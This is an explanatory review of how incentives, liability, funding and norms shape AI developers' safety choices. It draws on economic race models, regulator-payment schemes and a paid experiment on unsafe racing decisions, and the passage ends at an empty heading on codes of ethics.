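# How funding and norms affect the building of dangerous AI models and datasets

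## The claim and what would count as evidence for it

Artificial intelligence (AI) models are computer programs whose behaviour comes from training on large amounts of data rather than from hand-written rules. A dangerous model is one that makes serious harm markedly easier, such as a model that may help someone develop a biological weapon, break into computer systems, or produce sexual images of a real person. Engineers have methods of varying quality for making models less dangerous. Many writers in economics, law and computer science hold that these methods explain only part of how much danger the industry produces, and that incentives explain much of the rest. An incentive is anything that changes what a choice is worth to the developer, such as money, prestige, access, legal liability or punishment. Norms are shared expectations about proper conduct that people enforce by approval and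 criticism, and they work alongside incentives. If these writers are right, a research grant or a conference rule might reduce danger as reliably as a new safety method.

### From raw data to a released model

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment of the science written for policymakers by over 100 independent experts, divides the making of a model into stages. To build a language model, a system that writes text and code on request, a company first gathers text, mostly from the internet, and cleans it. Its staff decide the dataset's composition, meaning what it includes and leaves out. If they keep detailed laboratory papers on dangerous pathogens, the model can learn from them. Several experiments suggest that if they remove such papers before the main training starts (pretraining data filtering), the model may never acquire the knowledge, though filtering takes staff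 time and can also remove harmless biology.

The next stage is pretraining, in which a computer adjusts the billions or trillions of numbers in a network, called parameters or weights, until the network predicts text well. For a leading model this takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, and developing such a system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars. At this stage the company chooses how capable the model will be. It also largely commits to its earlier choice of data, because a developer who discovers hazardous documents after such an expensive run has a strong reason not to start again.

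Further training then turns the "base model" into a product. Staff show it examples of good answers (supervised fine-tuning), or have people rate its answers and adjust the weights towards those that raters prefer (reinforcement learning from human feedback). The company also decides at this stage what the model will refuse. It needs enough examples of refusals that the model declines dangerous requests, but not so many that it turns away honest customers. These examples are one kind of safety-focused dataset, a term that also covers filtered training text and safety tests.

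Developers test models mainly through benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a score, and red-teaming, in which people play the part of attackers and look for requests that get past the refusals. Developers choose how hard to look and whether to delay the release when the results are bad. Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI safety is not a model property*, point to an incentive not to run some tests. A developer who finds that a model gives a dangerous answer can train the answer away and avoid bad press. A developer who finds that the model is useful for hacking in general can't fix this the same way, and must either hold the model back or release it knowingly.

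The company's last large choice is how to release the model. It can keep the weights on its own servers, where it can screen requests and close the accounts of people who misuse the model, or it can publish the weights for anyone to download, run and alter. It cannot recall an open-weight model, and others can strip out the safeguards fairly easily. Some will train the model further and share the resulting model variant, often as a small add-on file called a LoRA. With either kind of release, the company may publish a model card, a standard document on the model's intended uses and risks, and a datasheet, which does the same for a dataset.

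### Who rewards the choices

No single party oversees this sequence. Several groups have some means of influencing it, but most of those means affect only a few steps.

| Who | What they can give or withhold | Choices within their reach |
|---|---|---|
| Customers | Fees, or a move to a competitor | Refusals and reliability; they rarely see the data |
| Investors | Capital, and pressure for early revenue | Time for testing, date of release |
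| Research funders | Grants, with or without conditions | Which safety datasets and tests exist at all |
| Conferences | Acceptance of a paper and the prestige it brings | Documentation, publication of datasets |
| Hosting platforms | Visibility, warnings, removal | Circulation of open weights and variants |
| Employees | Their labour, resignation, public protest | Any step they know about |
| Insurers | Cover, and its price | Testing and auditing before use |
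| Governments | Contracts, fines, liability rules, bans | Any step that the law covers |

The safety cost counts against these rewards. It is the money, time or performance that a developer loses by building the safer version. In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019), Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, all then at the developer OpenAI, list its parts as data curation, testing, research into social effects, lower performance, and lucrative products that the company declines to build. They stress delay most, because the company may lose the advantage of being first. They concede that this advantage is uncertain, since companies that enter a market late can copy the leader's research and learn from its mistakes, and in many industries they have done better. A company gains little by rushing if being first is worth little.

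### Why developers bear only part of the harm

If buyers knew exactly how risky each product was and all the harm fell on them, they would pay less for risky products, and companies would spend the right amount on safety to protect their sales, without outside intervention. The argument that AI developers spend too little on safety depends on these conditions not holding. Its central concept is the externality, a cost that falls on people who are neither the seller nor the buyer.

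Suppose a developer spends *s* on safety, *p(s)* is the resulting probability of a harm of size *H*, and the developer bears a share *k* of that harm. Society would want to minimise *s + p(s)H*, but the developer minimises *s + k·p(s)H*. The developer stops spending when one more dollar on safety would reduce its own expected loss by exactly one dollar. At that point, the same dollar would reduce the total expected harm by 1/*k* dollars. If the developer bears a tenth of the harm, it stops when another dollar would still prevent ten dollars of expected harm.

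Askell and colleagues give several reasons why *k* is small. The victims are often third parties. For example, a biased tool for predicting reoffending harms defendants, not the court that bought it. Some harms, such as a general loss of trust in what people read online, are too diffuse to attribute to one company. The damage from a catastrophe could also exceed everything that the company and its insurer own, and they would not pay the excess. *From Principles to Rules* (2024), a legal study of regulation for the most capable models, makes the same point. The law does not reliably correct these problems. Responsibility is spread over the model's developer, the firm that built an application on it and the person who used it, and according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* it remains unclear whether existing liability rules can deal with that. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (2026)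 adds that releasing a powerful model serves good and malicious users together, so a company may profit from the same release that enables misuse.

A milder form of the problem arises inside the industry. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models one company that supplies a language model to several competing firms, such as travel agencies that run chatbots. Bad legal advice from a chatbot hurts the agencies but not the supplier. The supplier still has some reason to invest in safety, because a safer model lets it bargain for a higher fee, but it collects only part of the gain and may therefore invest too little. The agencies generally invest more than would maximise the industry's total profits, because they compete with one another, so competition does not always reduce safety. The result is purely theoretical, and Tsoy leaves out catastrophic risks.

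Setting *k* at zero would be a mistake, because companies lose customers and reputation after accidents, and people with consciences work in them. Askell and colleagues treat developers as pure profit-seekers only as a worst case, and warn that assuming this can help make it true. They also ask why drug companies, which gain a great deal from speed, have not cut safety to a minimum. Their most plausible answer is that regulation, liability and the market already make drug companies pay for more of the harm. If so, the shortfall in AI safety comes from the institutions around AI and could change with them.

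### Three claims under one name

Writers who stress incentives make different claims. The most modest, called the adoption claim here, is that incentives decide whether developers use existing safety techniques. The steering claim is that changing incentives changes what developers build. The priority claim is that incentives matter more than technical work. Evidence for one of these claims is often weak evidence for another.

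The adoption claim has good support from people with no obvious reason to favour it. Casper, Mindermann, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, set out an agenda for technical research, and yet they state that existing methods could have prevented many recent incidents, and that better methods will not be enough without stronger incentives and accountability. Their clearest case is child safety and image-based abuse. There they judge the science comparatively mature and name as the main constraints standardisation, adoption, and safeguards that people cannot easily strip out. (The last of these is still partly a technical problem.)

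File formats are a smaller example. A model saved in the common "pickle" format can run hidden code on the computer of anyone who opens it, while a newer format, Safetensors, stores only the numbers. *An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution* (2026) compares several sites where people share models and finds that few developers have switched, even though Hugging Face, one of the largest such sites, scans files and displays warnings. The study suggests that inconvenience, inertia and a lack of incentives are the reasons, but it infers these from the low uptake and does not measure how much each contributes. In general, evidence that developers could have used a technique but didn't does not show that a reward would have changed their choice, because they might not have known about the technique.

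The steering claim needs more evidence, since somebody must change the incentive and developers must respond as intended. *AI Governance through Markets* (2025) proposes four levers: insurance, auditing, procurement, and due diligence (the checks that an investor or buyer makes before a deal). *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) describes how auditing might influence developers. Some insurers have begun to exclude harms from AI, which leaves business customers exposed. If it becomes clear who bears the risk, and if audits carry real information about safety, those customers will have a financial reason to prefer audited models, which gives developers a reason to seek audits. Each step is plausible but uncertain, and the same paper treats legal mandates as a hedge in case market forces prove too weak. Developers may also respond in unintended ways. Tsoy reports that weak safety regulation backfires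 in an earlier theoretical model by Laufer and colleagues, but not in Tsoy's own model, which makes different assumptions about costs and competition.

O'Reilly (2024), in *To understand the risks posed by AI, follow the money*, comes closest to the priority claim. He argues that the harms of social media, search and recommendation systems were "never an engineering issue" but one of financial incentives. His main evidence is research on Amazon's shop, where the most-clicked advertisements were on average 17% more expensive than the best ordinary results and ranked 33% lower by Amazon's own measures of quality, price and popularity. Amazon replied that the research misrepresents and overstates limited data. Even if the figures are accurate, the example favours his argument, because Amazon already had an algorithm that found good products and only had to keep using it. It is therefore another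 example of the adoption claim, since the technique worked but financial incentives favoured something else.

No such technique is ready to use for several of the gravest hazards. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says that researchers cannot yet train models reliably to behave as intended, or give quantified assurance that a model will avoid a specific harm. Casper and colleagues also hold that current science does not adequately cover some severe risks. This is the best argument against the priority claim, because without a working technique there is nothing to reward. Fining a company for releasing open weights with removable safeguards cannot produce safeguards that can't be removed, although it may persuade the company not to publish the weights. Rewarding safety also requires a way to measure it, because if neither the company nor the regulator can tell a safe model from an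 unsafe one, the money will go to whatever looks safe.

Narayanan and Kapoor think that work on the model itself can do little against misuse. They observe that the text of a fraudulent email is ordinary, and that the malicious content is on the web page it links to, which the model has no access to. Their argument doesn't clearly support the priority claim, because the defences they recommend, such as email scanners and lists of blocked addresses, are also technical work, done outside the model. A reply, *AI safety is sometimes a model property* (2024), accepts part of their case but maintains that some interventions do belong in the model, depending on the hazard.

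The priority claim probably holds in some areas and not in others. Incentives and techniques each achieve little without the other, since a method has to be used to prevent anything, and a prize can't produce a method that nobody is able to invent. Incentives are scarcer for preventing abusive images, where much of the science exists, while techniques are scarcer for tamper-proof open weights, where much of it does not. Incentives also influence which methods researchers try to invent, so the two are hard to separate over a decade, even if they are easy to separate this year.

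### Four outcomes, and the problem of comparison

A study of incentives can look for change in four places. Developers' promises, principles and stated intentions are the weakest evidence. Model cards, datasheets and reports of test results are somewhat stronger, because they commit developers to details that others can check. The datasets and models themselves are stronger still, since they show whether hazardous papers have been removed and whether the models reliably refuse dangerous requests. The fourth place is the number of dangerous models and how much people use them, which is the outcome that matters most to potential victims.

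A change in funding or norms can stop short of changing what gets built. A company can publish a framework for managing severe risks and still train the same model it would have trained without one. A November 2025 update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* found that the number of companies with such a published framework had more than doubled, but that developers often apply safeguards inconsistently and the overall effect of these measures remains uncertain.

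The last step is the hardest because it depends on people the incentive did not affect. Imagine ten makers of image generators, nine of whom respond to criticism by removing sexual images from their training data. Their statements, documents and datasets all improve. But if the tenth publishes the weights of an unfiltered model, people who want abusive images will download that one, and the number of victims may barely fall. Something like this seems to have happened with "nudification", the use of AI to undress people in photographs. Casper and colleagues attribute its growth to capable open models and to some commercial providers without effective safeguards. They also put open-weight models only 3 to 12 months behind the best closed ones on common benchmarks, so a capability that one developer withholds may soon be available from another. One company's restraint matters more when very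 few others can build the model, though even then it may only cause a delay.

Cause is also hard to establish. The effect of an incentive is the difference between what developers did and what they would have done without it, and a before-and-after comparison does not measure that. Twelve companies published or updated their risk frameworks in 2025. In the same year, the European Union issued a code of practice for general-purpose models, California passed a law on transparency about safety frameworks, and several developers found that they could no longer rule out that their new models would help novices make weapons. Any of these might have prompted the companies to act, as might imitation of one another, and we cannot determine which from the number of frameworks.

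A comparison group helps separate a grant's effect from changes that would have happened anyway. Suppose that a funder pays laboratories to build safety datasets, and the winners go from two datasets a year to five. The grants appear to have added three a year, but if similar applicants whom the funder narrowly rejected went from two to four over the same period, the better estimate is one. This estimate depends on how similar the groups are, and it assumes that the grants did not change what the rejected laboratories did. A before-and-after comparison can also understate an effect. If competition would have cut a developer's testing from eight weeks to four, and a new liability rule kept it at eight, the rule's effect is four weeks even though testing time did not change.

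## What models of competition predict about rewards, penalties and safety costs

In a mathematical model, a researcher can raise a reward or a fine, hold everything else constant, and work out how self-interested developers would respond. Records of a real industry seldom allow this comparison. But the researcher also chooses what the developers want and know, so a model can't establish the steering claim. It can show which conditions must hold for the claim to be true. In several of the models below, a well-meant incentive has no effect or does harm.

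### Cutting precautions to finish first

In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) model *n* teams competing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team gets a random capability between 0 and *μ*, then chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete precautions). Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's project succeeds with probability equal to its safety level and otherwise ends in disaster. Success is worth 1 to the winner, and disaster is worth 0 to everybody. When a rival succeeds, the losing teams get 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity. At *e* = 0 a team values a rival's success as much as its own, and at *e* = 1 it considers a rival's success no better than a disaster.

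The solution is a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no team can gain by departing alone. In the simplest case no team knows anyone's capability, its own included. A team that lowers its safety level by a small amount *ε* raises its chance of winning by *ε*/*μ*, and winning instead of losing is worth *e* times the safety level. But the team would have won one race in *n* anyway, and it has now made those victories riskier, which costs it *ε*/*n*. It stops cutting when the gain equals the loss, which happens at

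safety level = *μ* / (*e* × *n*).

The chance of disaster is 1 minus this figure. If *μ* is larger than *e* × *n*, every team takes complete precautions. With *μ* = 1 and full enmity, two teams have a 50% chance of disaster and five teams have an 80% chance. If enmity falls by half, two teams take complete precautions, but five teams still have a 60% chance of disaster.

The number *μ* measures how much skill matters compared with cutting corners. When *μ* is large, a team gains little by skimping on safety. Armstrong and colleagues think that *μ* depends mostly on the technology, and that outsiders can do more to change the enmity between teams and the number of teams, for example by encouraging joint projects and mergers.

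The model's least expected result is that knowledge makes the race more dangerous. With two teams, full enmity and *μ* = 2, the danger is zero if the teams know nothing about capabilities and 33% if each knows only its own. It rises to 42% if each knows both, because a leader who sees a rival close behind gives up precautions to stay in front. When enmity is low and skill matters little, knowing both capabilities can be less dangerous than knowing only one's own. Extra teams can also lower the danger instead of raising it when teams know only their own capability, because only weak teams then take risks, and a weak team seldom wins against many others. With *e* = 0.5 and *μ* = 5, going from two teams to five lowers the danger from 3% to about 1.3%.

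*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can speed up, slow down or pause at any moment, and reaches nearly the opposite result to the older model. If a firm can hide its progress until it releases a product, it can build a longer lead before its rival reacts, which makes mutual restraint harder to sustain. Teams in the older model choose once, so they can use information only to compete, while firms that choose repeatedly can also use it to check on each other. Real developers choose repeatedly, which favours the newer result, although they see only part of what their rivals are doing. It would therefore be rash to conclude from the older model that developers should keep secrets from one another.

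### The range in which careless work pays

*To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) assumes that developers learn by imitation instead of calculating an equilibrium, as in evolutionary game theory, a branch of mathematics that biologists first used to study competing animals.

In the model, two teams from a population of a hundred race to finish a project that takes *W* rounds if done safely. A safe team pays a cost *c* each round and moves at speed 1. An unsafe team avoids that cost and moves at a speed *s* greater than 1, but runs a risk *p* of a disaster that wipes out everything it has earned. Each round brings a small income, and the first team to finish wins a large prize *B*, which is split equally in a tie. Afterwards, teams tend to copy whoever earned more, and occasionally one picks a way of working at random. The model predicts how much time the population spends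 in each way of working.

In a short race, the prize is much larger than the other gains and costs. With the paper's figures, it is worth 100 per round, compared with a shared income of 4 and a safety cost of 1, so we can ignore the smaller amounts and measure payoffs in units of *B*/*W*, the prize per round.

1. Two safe teams tie, and each earns 1/2.
2. Two unsafe teams also tie but finish *s* times sooner. Each earns *s*/2 per round and keeps it with probability 1 − *p*, which makes (1 − *p*)*s*/2.
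3. If an unsafe team meets a safe one, it takes the whole prize and expects (1 − *p*)*s*. The safe team gets nothing.

Teams as a group do better when all are safe if 1/2 is more than (1 − *p*)*s*/2, which means that *p* > 1 − 1/*s*. Imitation follows a different rule, since it favours the strategy that earns more against an even mixture of opponents. Safe work earns 1/2 + 0 against the two kinds of opponent, and unsafe work earns (1 − *p*)(*s* + *s*/2). Safe work therefore spreads only if *p* > 1 − 1/(3*s*). Between the two thresholds lies what the authors call the dilemma zone:

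1 − 1/*s* < *p* < 1 − 1/(3*s*).

For a speed advantage of 1.5, the lower limit is 1 − 1/1.5 = 0.33 and the upper limit is 1 − 1/4.5 = 0.78. If the probability that careless work leads to disaster is between 33% and 78%, developers would be better off if they were all careful, but they end up careless. At 60%, for instance, two competing teams earn 0.5 each if both are safe and 0.3 each if both are unsafe, but a team that turns unsafe while its rival stays safe earns 0.6.

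When the chance of disaster is above 78%, fear of it keeps developers careful without any rule. Below 33%, carelessness is better for the group as well as for the individual developer, and Han and colleagues warn that regulation would only destroy benefits. In long races, by contrast, income from each round matters more than a distant prize. They find that safe strategies usually prevail in these races, and under some conditions they would even encourage more risk.

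The safety cost *c* appears in neither limit. In a short race for a large prize, a grant that covers a developer's safety costs would hardly change its conduct, because the developer fears delay. A grant for extra staff or computers might change it by making careful work faster.

### Rewards and punishments between rivals

*Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2020) models incentives that competitors impose on each other. A safe team can punish an unsafe rival by slowing it down, for example by reporting it to the authorities or refusing to collaborate. It can reward a safe rival by speeding it up with knowledge or staff. Either action also slows the team that takes it. This is closer to a norm than to a grant, because peers enforce it at the expense of their own progress.

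Punishment works best when it is severe. If it stops the unsafe team completely, safe behaviour prevails throughout the dilemma zone, even when the punisher has to stop as well. Milder punishment makes safe behaviour prevail in only part of the zone. But if punishment sets the punisher back only a little and the unsafe team a lot, it also eliminates risk-taking below the zone, where developers as a group would have gained from it. The paper calls this over-regulation.

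A reward has to speed up the recipient by more than it slows the giver. If it does, teams that give rewards can displace unsafe ones at any risk above 1 − (1 + speedup − slowdown)/(3*s*). With *s* = 1.5, a speedup of 3 and a slowdown of 1.5, this limit drops from 78% without rewards to 44%. However, safe teams can free-ride by accepting rewards and giving none. They do better than the teams that give rewards, so the givers die out, and unsafe teams can then return. In the simulations, rewards still reduced unsafe work, although the teams giving them stayed rare. A foundation or government that pays from outside the race would not face this problem, because it has no position in the race to lose.

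Han and colleagues recommend rewards when the level of risk is unknown, because rewards did no harm below the dilemma zone, and punishments when the risk is known to be high. This advice depends on what they count as harm. They judge what is better for the group by how the developers fare, and in their basic model a disaster ruins only the careless developer. They report that their main results hold when racing teams share the setback, but this still leaves out harm to the public. If bystanders suffer too, society would refuse some of the risks below 33%, and punishing developers for taking those risks would not be over-regulation.

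### What makes restraint rational

A developer's choice also depends on what it expects of others. Askell and colleagues set this out with four payoffs. A company gets *a* if both companies develop responsibly, *b* if it alone does, *c* if it alone doesn't (no longer the safety cost), and *d* if neither does. If *t* is its confidence that the other will be responsible, then responsible development is rational when

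*t* × *a* + (1 − *t*) × *b* > *t* × *c* + (1 − *t*) × *d*.

The five conditions for cooperation follow from the terms. Companies are more likely to cooperate if they trust each other (high *t*), if they gain much from joint restraint (high *a*), if a company that is careful alone loses little (high *b*), if one that cheats alone gains little (low *c*), and if general carelessness is bad for all (low *d*). Customers who pay more for safe products raise *a* and *b*. Fines and liability lower *c* and *d*.

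In the evolutionary model, this can require a lot of trust. At a disaster risk of 70% and a speed advantage of 1.5, a careful company gets 0.5 if its rival is also careful (*a*) and nothing if its rival is careless (*b*). A careless company gets 0.45 against a careful rival (*c*) and 0.225 against a careless one (*d*). With these payoffs, a company does better by being careful only if it is at least 82% confident that its rival will be careful too. A fine of 0.1 for careless work lowers the necessary confidence to 45%, as does a reward of 0.1 for careful work. A modest incentive can therefore have a large effect when developers already want to be careful but doubt one another. At a disaster risk of 60%, careless work has the higher payoff whatever the rival does, so trust alone is not enough to make a company careful.

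Askell and colleagues expect companies to cooperate more on safety when they deal with each other repeatedly, because they can retaliate against a company that cheats and have reputations to protect. Han and colleagues tested a retaliatory strategy in which a team starts out safe and then copies its rival's last move. It made no difference in a short race, because an unsafe team can win the prize before retaliation matters. Cooperation through reputation is therefore more plausible when companies compete for customers over a long period than when they race towards one decisive invention.

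Askell and colleagues also compare two older schemes of industry self-regulation. Observers generally consider the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which inspects American nuclear plants, more successful than the chemical industry's Responsible Care programme. One possible reason is that a government regulator monitors the nuclear scheme and can impose sanctions. Two cases can't prove this explanation, but they fit the inequality, in which a promise has no effect unless it raises *t* or changes a payoff.

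### Paying the people who inspect

A fine requires someone who can detect careless work. Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2023), in *Both Eyes Open*, study a proposal under which every AI company must hire a licensed private regulator. The government pays these regulators, and the question is how. (None of this money goes to developers.)

A regulator can spend 1 on good tests, which catch an unsafe company 60% of the time, or spend nothing and catch nobody. The government can't see which it has done, but companies can, and they are careful only if their regulator is thorough. Under a bounty, the government pays a regulator for each unsafe company it catches. Under the alternative, called a vigilant incentive, the government pays every regulator and takes the money back if an unsafe company slips through. With a payment of 1.2, regulators earn the following.

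| Payment | Thorough regulator, careful companies | Lax regulator, careless companies |
|---|---|---|
| Bounty | −1 | 0 |
| Reward that the government can withdraw | 0.2 | 0 |

The bounty fails because a thorough regulator deters companies from misbehaving, then has nobody to catch and loses its investment. A larger bounty would not change that. The withdrawable reward works once it exceeds the extra cost of being thorough. Bova and colleagues warn that reputation would fail in the same way if regulators won business by exposing offenders, because it would then work like a bounty. Their own scheme depends on a government that can discover independently what a regulator missed. It also assumes that companies and regulators do not collude, although companies might pay regulators to approve their products.

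A reward can also be too generous, keeping regulators strict where the model's developers would gain from taking risks. Purely as an illustration, the paper considers language models with a 50% risk of disaster and a fourfold gain in speed from neglecting safety. Under its narrow definition of welfare, the dilemma zone then begins at a risk of 1 − 1/4, or 75%, so the paper concludes that regulation would mainly be excessive. Few members of the public would accept a 50% risk of disaster on those terms. When the analysis adds harm to outsiders worth a fifth of the benefit that society gets from having the technology early, over-regulation is no longer an important concern.

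### What a reward buys

This invented example leaves out racing to isolate the cost of a reward. In it, 100 developers have safety costs spread evenly from -$20,000 to $80,000, with one developer for each $1,000. A negative cost means the safer version earns more than it costs, perhaps because customers prefer it. Twenty developers have negative costs and build the safer version without a reward.

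Now a funder offers $30,000 to anyone who builds it. The fifty developers whose costs are below $30,000 accept, so the funder pays $1.5 million. Twenty of them would have built it without the reward, so $600,000 goes to people whose behaviour didn't change, and the funder's total cost is $50,000 for each of the thirty additional developers. Each further developer costs more. Raising the reward by $1,000 brings in one more developer but costs $81,000, because the funder must pay that developer $31,000 and each of the other fifty an extra $1,000.

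Suppose instead that researchers invent a technique that cuts everyone's safety cost by $30,000. Costs now range from minus $50,000 to plus $50,000, and again fifty developers build the safer version. A fine of $30,000 on the dangerous version would have the same effect, but the fifty developers who still build that version would pay $1.5 million in total and the funder would pay nothing. Incentives and techniques are therefore substitutes here. If the invention costs less than $1.5 million, it is a better purchase than the reward. It also keeps working after the money runs out, while the funder has to pay the reward again for the next generation of models. These assumptions don't support the priority claim, because which approach is better depends on prices.

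In all three cases, fifty developers still build the dangerous version. If each dangerous model harms only its own users, a fall from eighty to fifty prevents more than a third of the harm. The same fall achieves much less if a single model could cause a disaster. If each model has an independent 2% chance of causing one, the overall chance falls from 80% to 64%. At 10% each, it falls only from 99.98% to 99.5%. To prevent such a disaster, a funder needs to reach the most reluctant developers, whose costs are highest and whom a voluntary reward reaches last. A ban or a strict condition of access to customers may then be the only affordable incentive.

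### Whether safety work can increase total risk

Some people who want more spending on regulation argue that safety research can make matters worse. If accidents become less likely, competitors may take more risks, much as a driver with better brakes may drive faster.

In the evolutionary model, making careless development slightly safer can make disaster more likely. With a speed advantage of 1.5 and an 80% risk of disaster from careless development, developers stay careful and disasters hardly ever happen. If a new technique lowers that risk to 75%, it falls inside the dilemma zone, developers turn careless, and the chance of disaster rises from almost nothing to about 75%. The jump is abrupt because developers in the model can only be careful or careless, but the direction of the effect does not depend on that.

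A technique that makes careful development faster has the opposite effect. If it cuts the speed advantage of careless work from 1.5 to 1.2, the upper limit of the zone falls to 72%, and developers are careful again at a risk of 75%. The danger also falls in Armstrong and colleagues' model. Halving the amount that precautions take off a team's score has the same effect as doubling *μ*, which for five hostile teams with *μ* = 1 lowers the danger from 80% to 60%. So the objection applies to techniques that make careless work less dangerous, but not to those that reduce the delay from being careful. Many real techniques probably do both.

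Fudenberg and Koh find a similar division. In their model, danger begins when the leading firm's capability passes a safety threshold, which rises steadily as safety research advances. A faster-rising threshold makes it easier for firms to hold back together, but a lower hazard at a given distance above the threshold makes racing more likely. Even with very rapid safety progress, each firm may still race if it expects the other to.

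*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models three companies that divide their computing power among capability research, safety research and customers. Safety knowledge accumulates and makes every later model less dangerous. When the companies race, they pass through the most dangerous period in 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. Requiring all of them to raise the share of computing power spent on safety from 5% to 25% lowers the chance to about 54%. A common speed limit would lower it much further, to about 4%, and stretch the period to 69 months. These figures illustrate a mechanism and are not forecasts, because Gan took the 18 months and the 75% from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and adjusted the model until racing companies chose the assumed speed.

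Gan's results also qualify the earlier account of externalities. Making each company bear the full harm would not end the race, since each would still want the prize for being first. The extra risk from racing, compared with a common rule, therefore has two causes: the contest for the prize and the harm that companies do not bear. Averaged over the two orders in which these can be removed, the contest accounts for 65% of the extra risk, or 44% if the danger at full speed is 25%. A liability rule addresses only the share caused by harm that companies do not bear.

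A second version of the objection is that cautious companies adopt each new safeguard and slow down while reckless ones ignore it, which makes the leader more likely to be reckless. This applies to safeguards that take time, but not to research that makes an existing safeguard cheaper. Such research helps the cautious company most, because that company was already paying for the safeguard. Favouring cautious companies can also backfire. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (2023) models subsidies for computing power and reports that helping a much more safety-conscious developer often improves safety, while helping one that is only somewhat more so can often be harmful. A plausible reason is that a small subsidy makes the race closer without ending it. Gan finds that when a single company adopts the slower pace, its rivals slow down only partway to it. Both results support rules that bind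 every company, and neither supports doing less safety research.

The last version of the argument is that small accidents alarm governments, so research that prevents them may delay laws that would prevent large ones. None of these models includes a government that learns from accidents, and the argument holds only if the resulting laws are good. Following it would also mean that researchers leave preventable harm in place in the hope of a government reaction that is uncertain. The argument is stronger as advice to funders, because a grant for safety work has little additional effect if companies would soon pay for the same work to protect their sales.

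### What the assumptions leave out

All these models describe development only by its speed and level of care. A developer who filters papers on pathogens out of the training data and one who tests refusals for an extra month both count as "safe", so the models cannot predict which dataset an incentive would change. They also assume that the danger comes from the race. Someone who downloads an open-weight model and alters it to produce abusive images is not competing for a prize, so none of the thresholds applies to that person.

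Nobody has measured the probability that careless development causes a disaster, or how much speed a company gains from carelessness. These numbers decide the outcome in the models, and a modest change in either can make a helpful penalty useless. Bova and colleagues acknowledge that learning by imitation may describe many small firms better than a few large ones. Askell and colleagues point out that real companies cooperate to varying degrees, may neglect safety unintentionally, and often can't tell whether a rival has kept an agreement. The models also can't show whether a company that announces a pause will keep to it.

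Some conclusions deserve more confidence because they hold under quite different assumptions. Delay deters developers more than expense does when the prize for being first is large, and restraint by one company achieves less than a rule for all. The predictions about information and the number of competitors are weaker because changing a model's details can reverse them. All of these predictions depend on people responding to risk and rivalry roughly as they do in the models. Researchers can test this by putting volunteers into such a race, as in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026).

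## Experiments on people making development choices

### A race for £2

For *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Elias Fernández Domingos and The Anh Han recruited paid participants through the website Prolific and paired them. Each participant played a company in a technological race. In every round, both players simultaneously chose between SAFE, which moved them one step forward, and UNSAFE, which moved them one and a half. The race lasted at least five rounds, and from then on each round had a 20% chance of being the last. The player ahead at the end won £2, and players who tied shared it.

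Unsafe moves also paid slightly more immediately: about 5 pence against a safe rival and 4 pence against an unsafe one, compared with 2 pence and 1 penny for a safe move. But the winner risked a setback, which wiped out everything they had earned in the race. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which the winner had chosen UNSAFE, multiplied by a maximum that the researchers set at 10%, 60% or 90%. With a maximum of 60%, a winner who chose UNSAFE half the time had a 30% chance of losing everything. Only the winner could suffer a setback, and it did not harm the other player, so the experiment involves no externality.

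Before collecting any data, the researchers publicly registered their predictions so that they could not choose a hypothesis to fit the results. They expected people to play safe more often when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%. In Han's earlier imitation model, developers with the same speed advantage become careful once the risk passes 78%. The researchers also expected participants' taste for risk, measured by a choice among six gambles, to predict how often they chose UNSAFE.

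Neither prediction held. Players in both groups chose UNSAFE about 56% of the time from the second round on, and their choice of gamble did not predict their moves. The difference between the groups is so close to zero that a large effect is unlikely.

This is still poor evidence that people ignore penalties in general, because an occasional unsafe move was a good bet in both groups. Suppose one player chooses UNSAFE once in nine rounds and the other never does. The first player wins the prize with a setback risk of 7% if the maximum is 60%, or 10% if the maximum is 90%, and can expect to earn £2.06 or £1.99 respectively, compared with £1.18 from a safe tie. Someone who always chooses UNSAFE loses much more from the higher maximum, as their expected earnings against the same rival fall from 97 pence to 24. That drop should have discouraged constant risk-taking, but the averages show no sign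 that it did.

The researchers added the group with a maximum of 10% after seeing that people did not behave as the original model predicted. Players in this group chose UNSAFE 64% of the time, more often than players in either of the other groups. (One caption in the paper reverses this difference.) The difference from each of the other groups is just significant at the 5% level. But the researchers ran the three groups one after another over more than a year, and the mix of people changed. South Africans made up 69% of the 10% group, 23% of the 60% group and 43% of the 90% group. Once the analysis allows for nationality, age, sex and taste for risk, the differences between the groups are no longer significant. A very low penalty may have made people more careless, but the evidence is weak.

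### What the rival did

Fernández Domingos and Han found no support for their predictions, then looked for other patterns in 2,888 decisions by 338 people. These later results are exploratory and need a new experiment to confirm them, because anyone who examines enough patterns will find some that look significant by chance.

In the strongest pattern, players whose own last move was safe had about 1.9 times the odds of choosing UNSAFE if their rival had just chosen it. In the type of statistical model that the researchers had registered in advance, the figure is only about 1.3 and narrowly misses significance (p = 0.057). That model may understate the rival's influence because it gives each pair its own general level of unsafe play, and two players who provoke each other throughout a race raise that level. Neither figure measures cause and effect, because every move depends on the whole history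 of the race.

The evidence for the finding in the paper's title is weaker. When both players had just played safe, each step of lead was associated with about a quarter lower odds of choosing UNSAFE, so players who were behind took more risks. This result is barely significant (p = 0.048) and is no longer significant when the analysis leaves out what the player did in the first round. After a player's own unsafe move, the estimates point slightly the other way, with leaders taking more risks. Even when players who were behind took more risks, fear of falling behind may not have been the reason. Only winners could suffer a setback, so a player who expected to lose gave up nothing by choosing UNSAFE and earned a few more pence.

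Every participant raced against a rival, so the experiment can't show that competition caused the unsafe moves. Participants may have chosen those moves because they looked like the better option. A follow-up could settle this by matching people with a computer program that picks its moves at random.

### A written code of ethics

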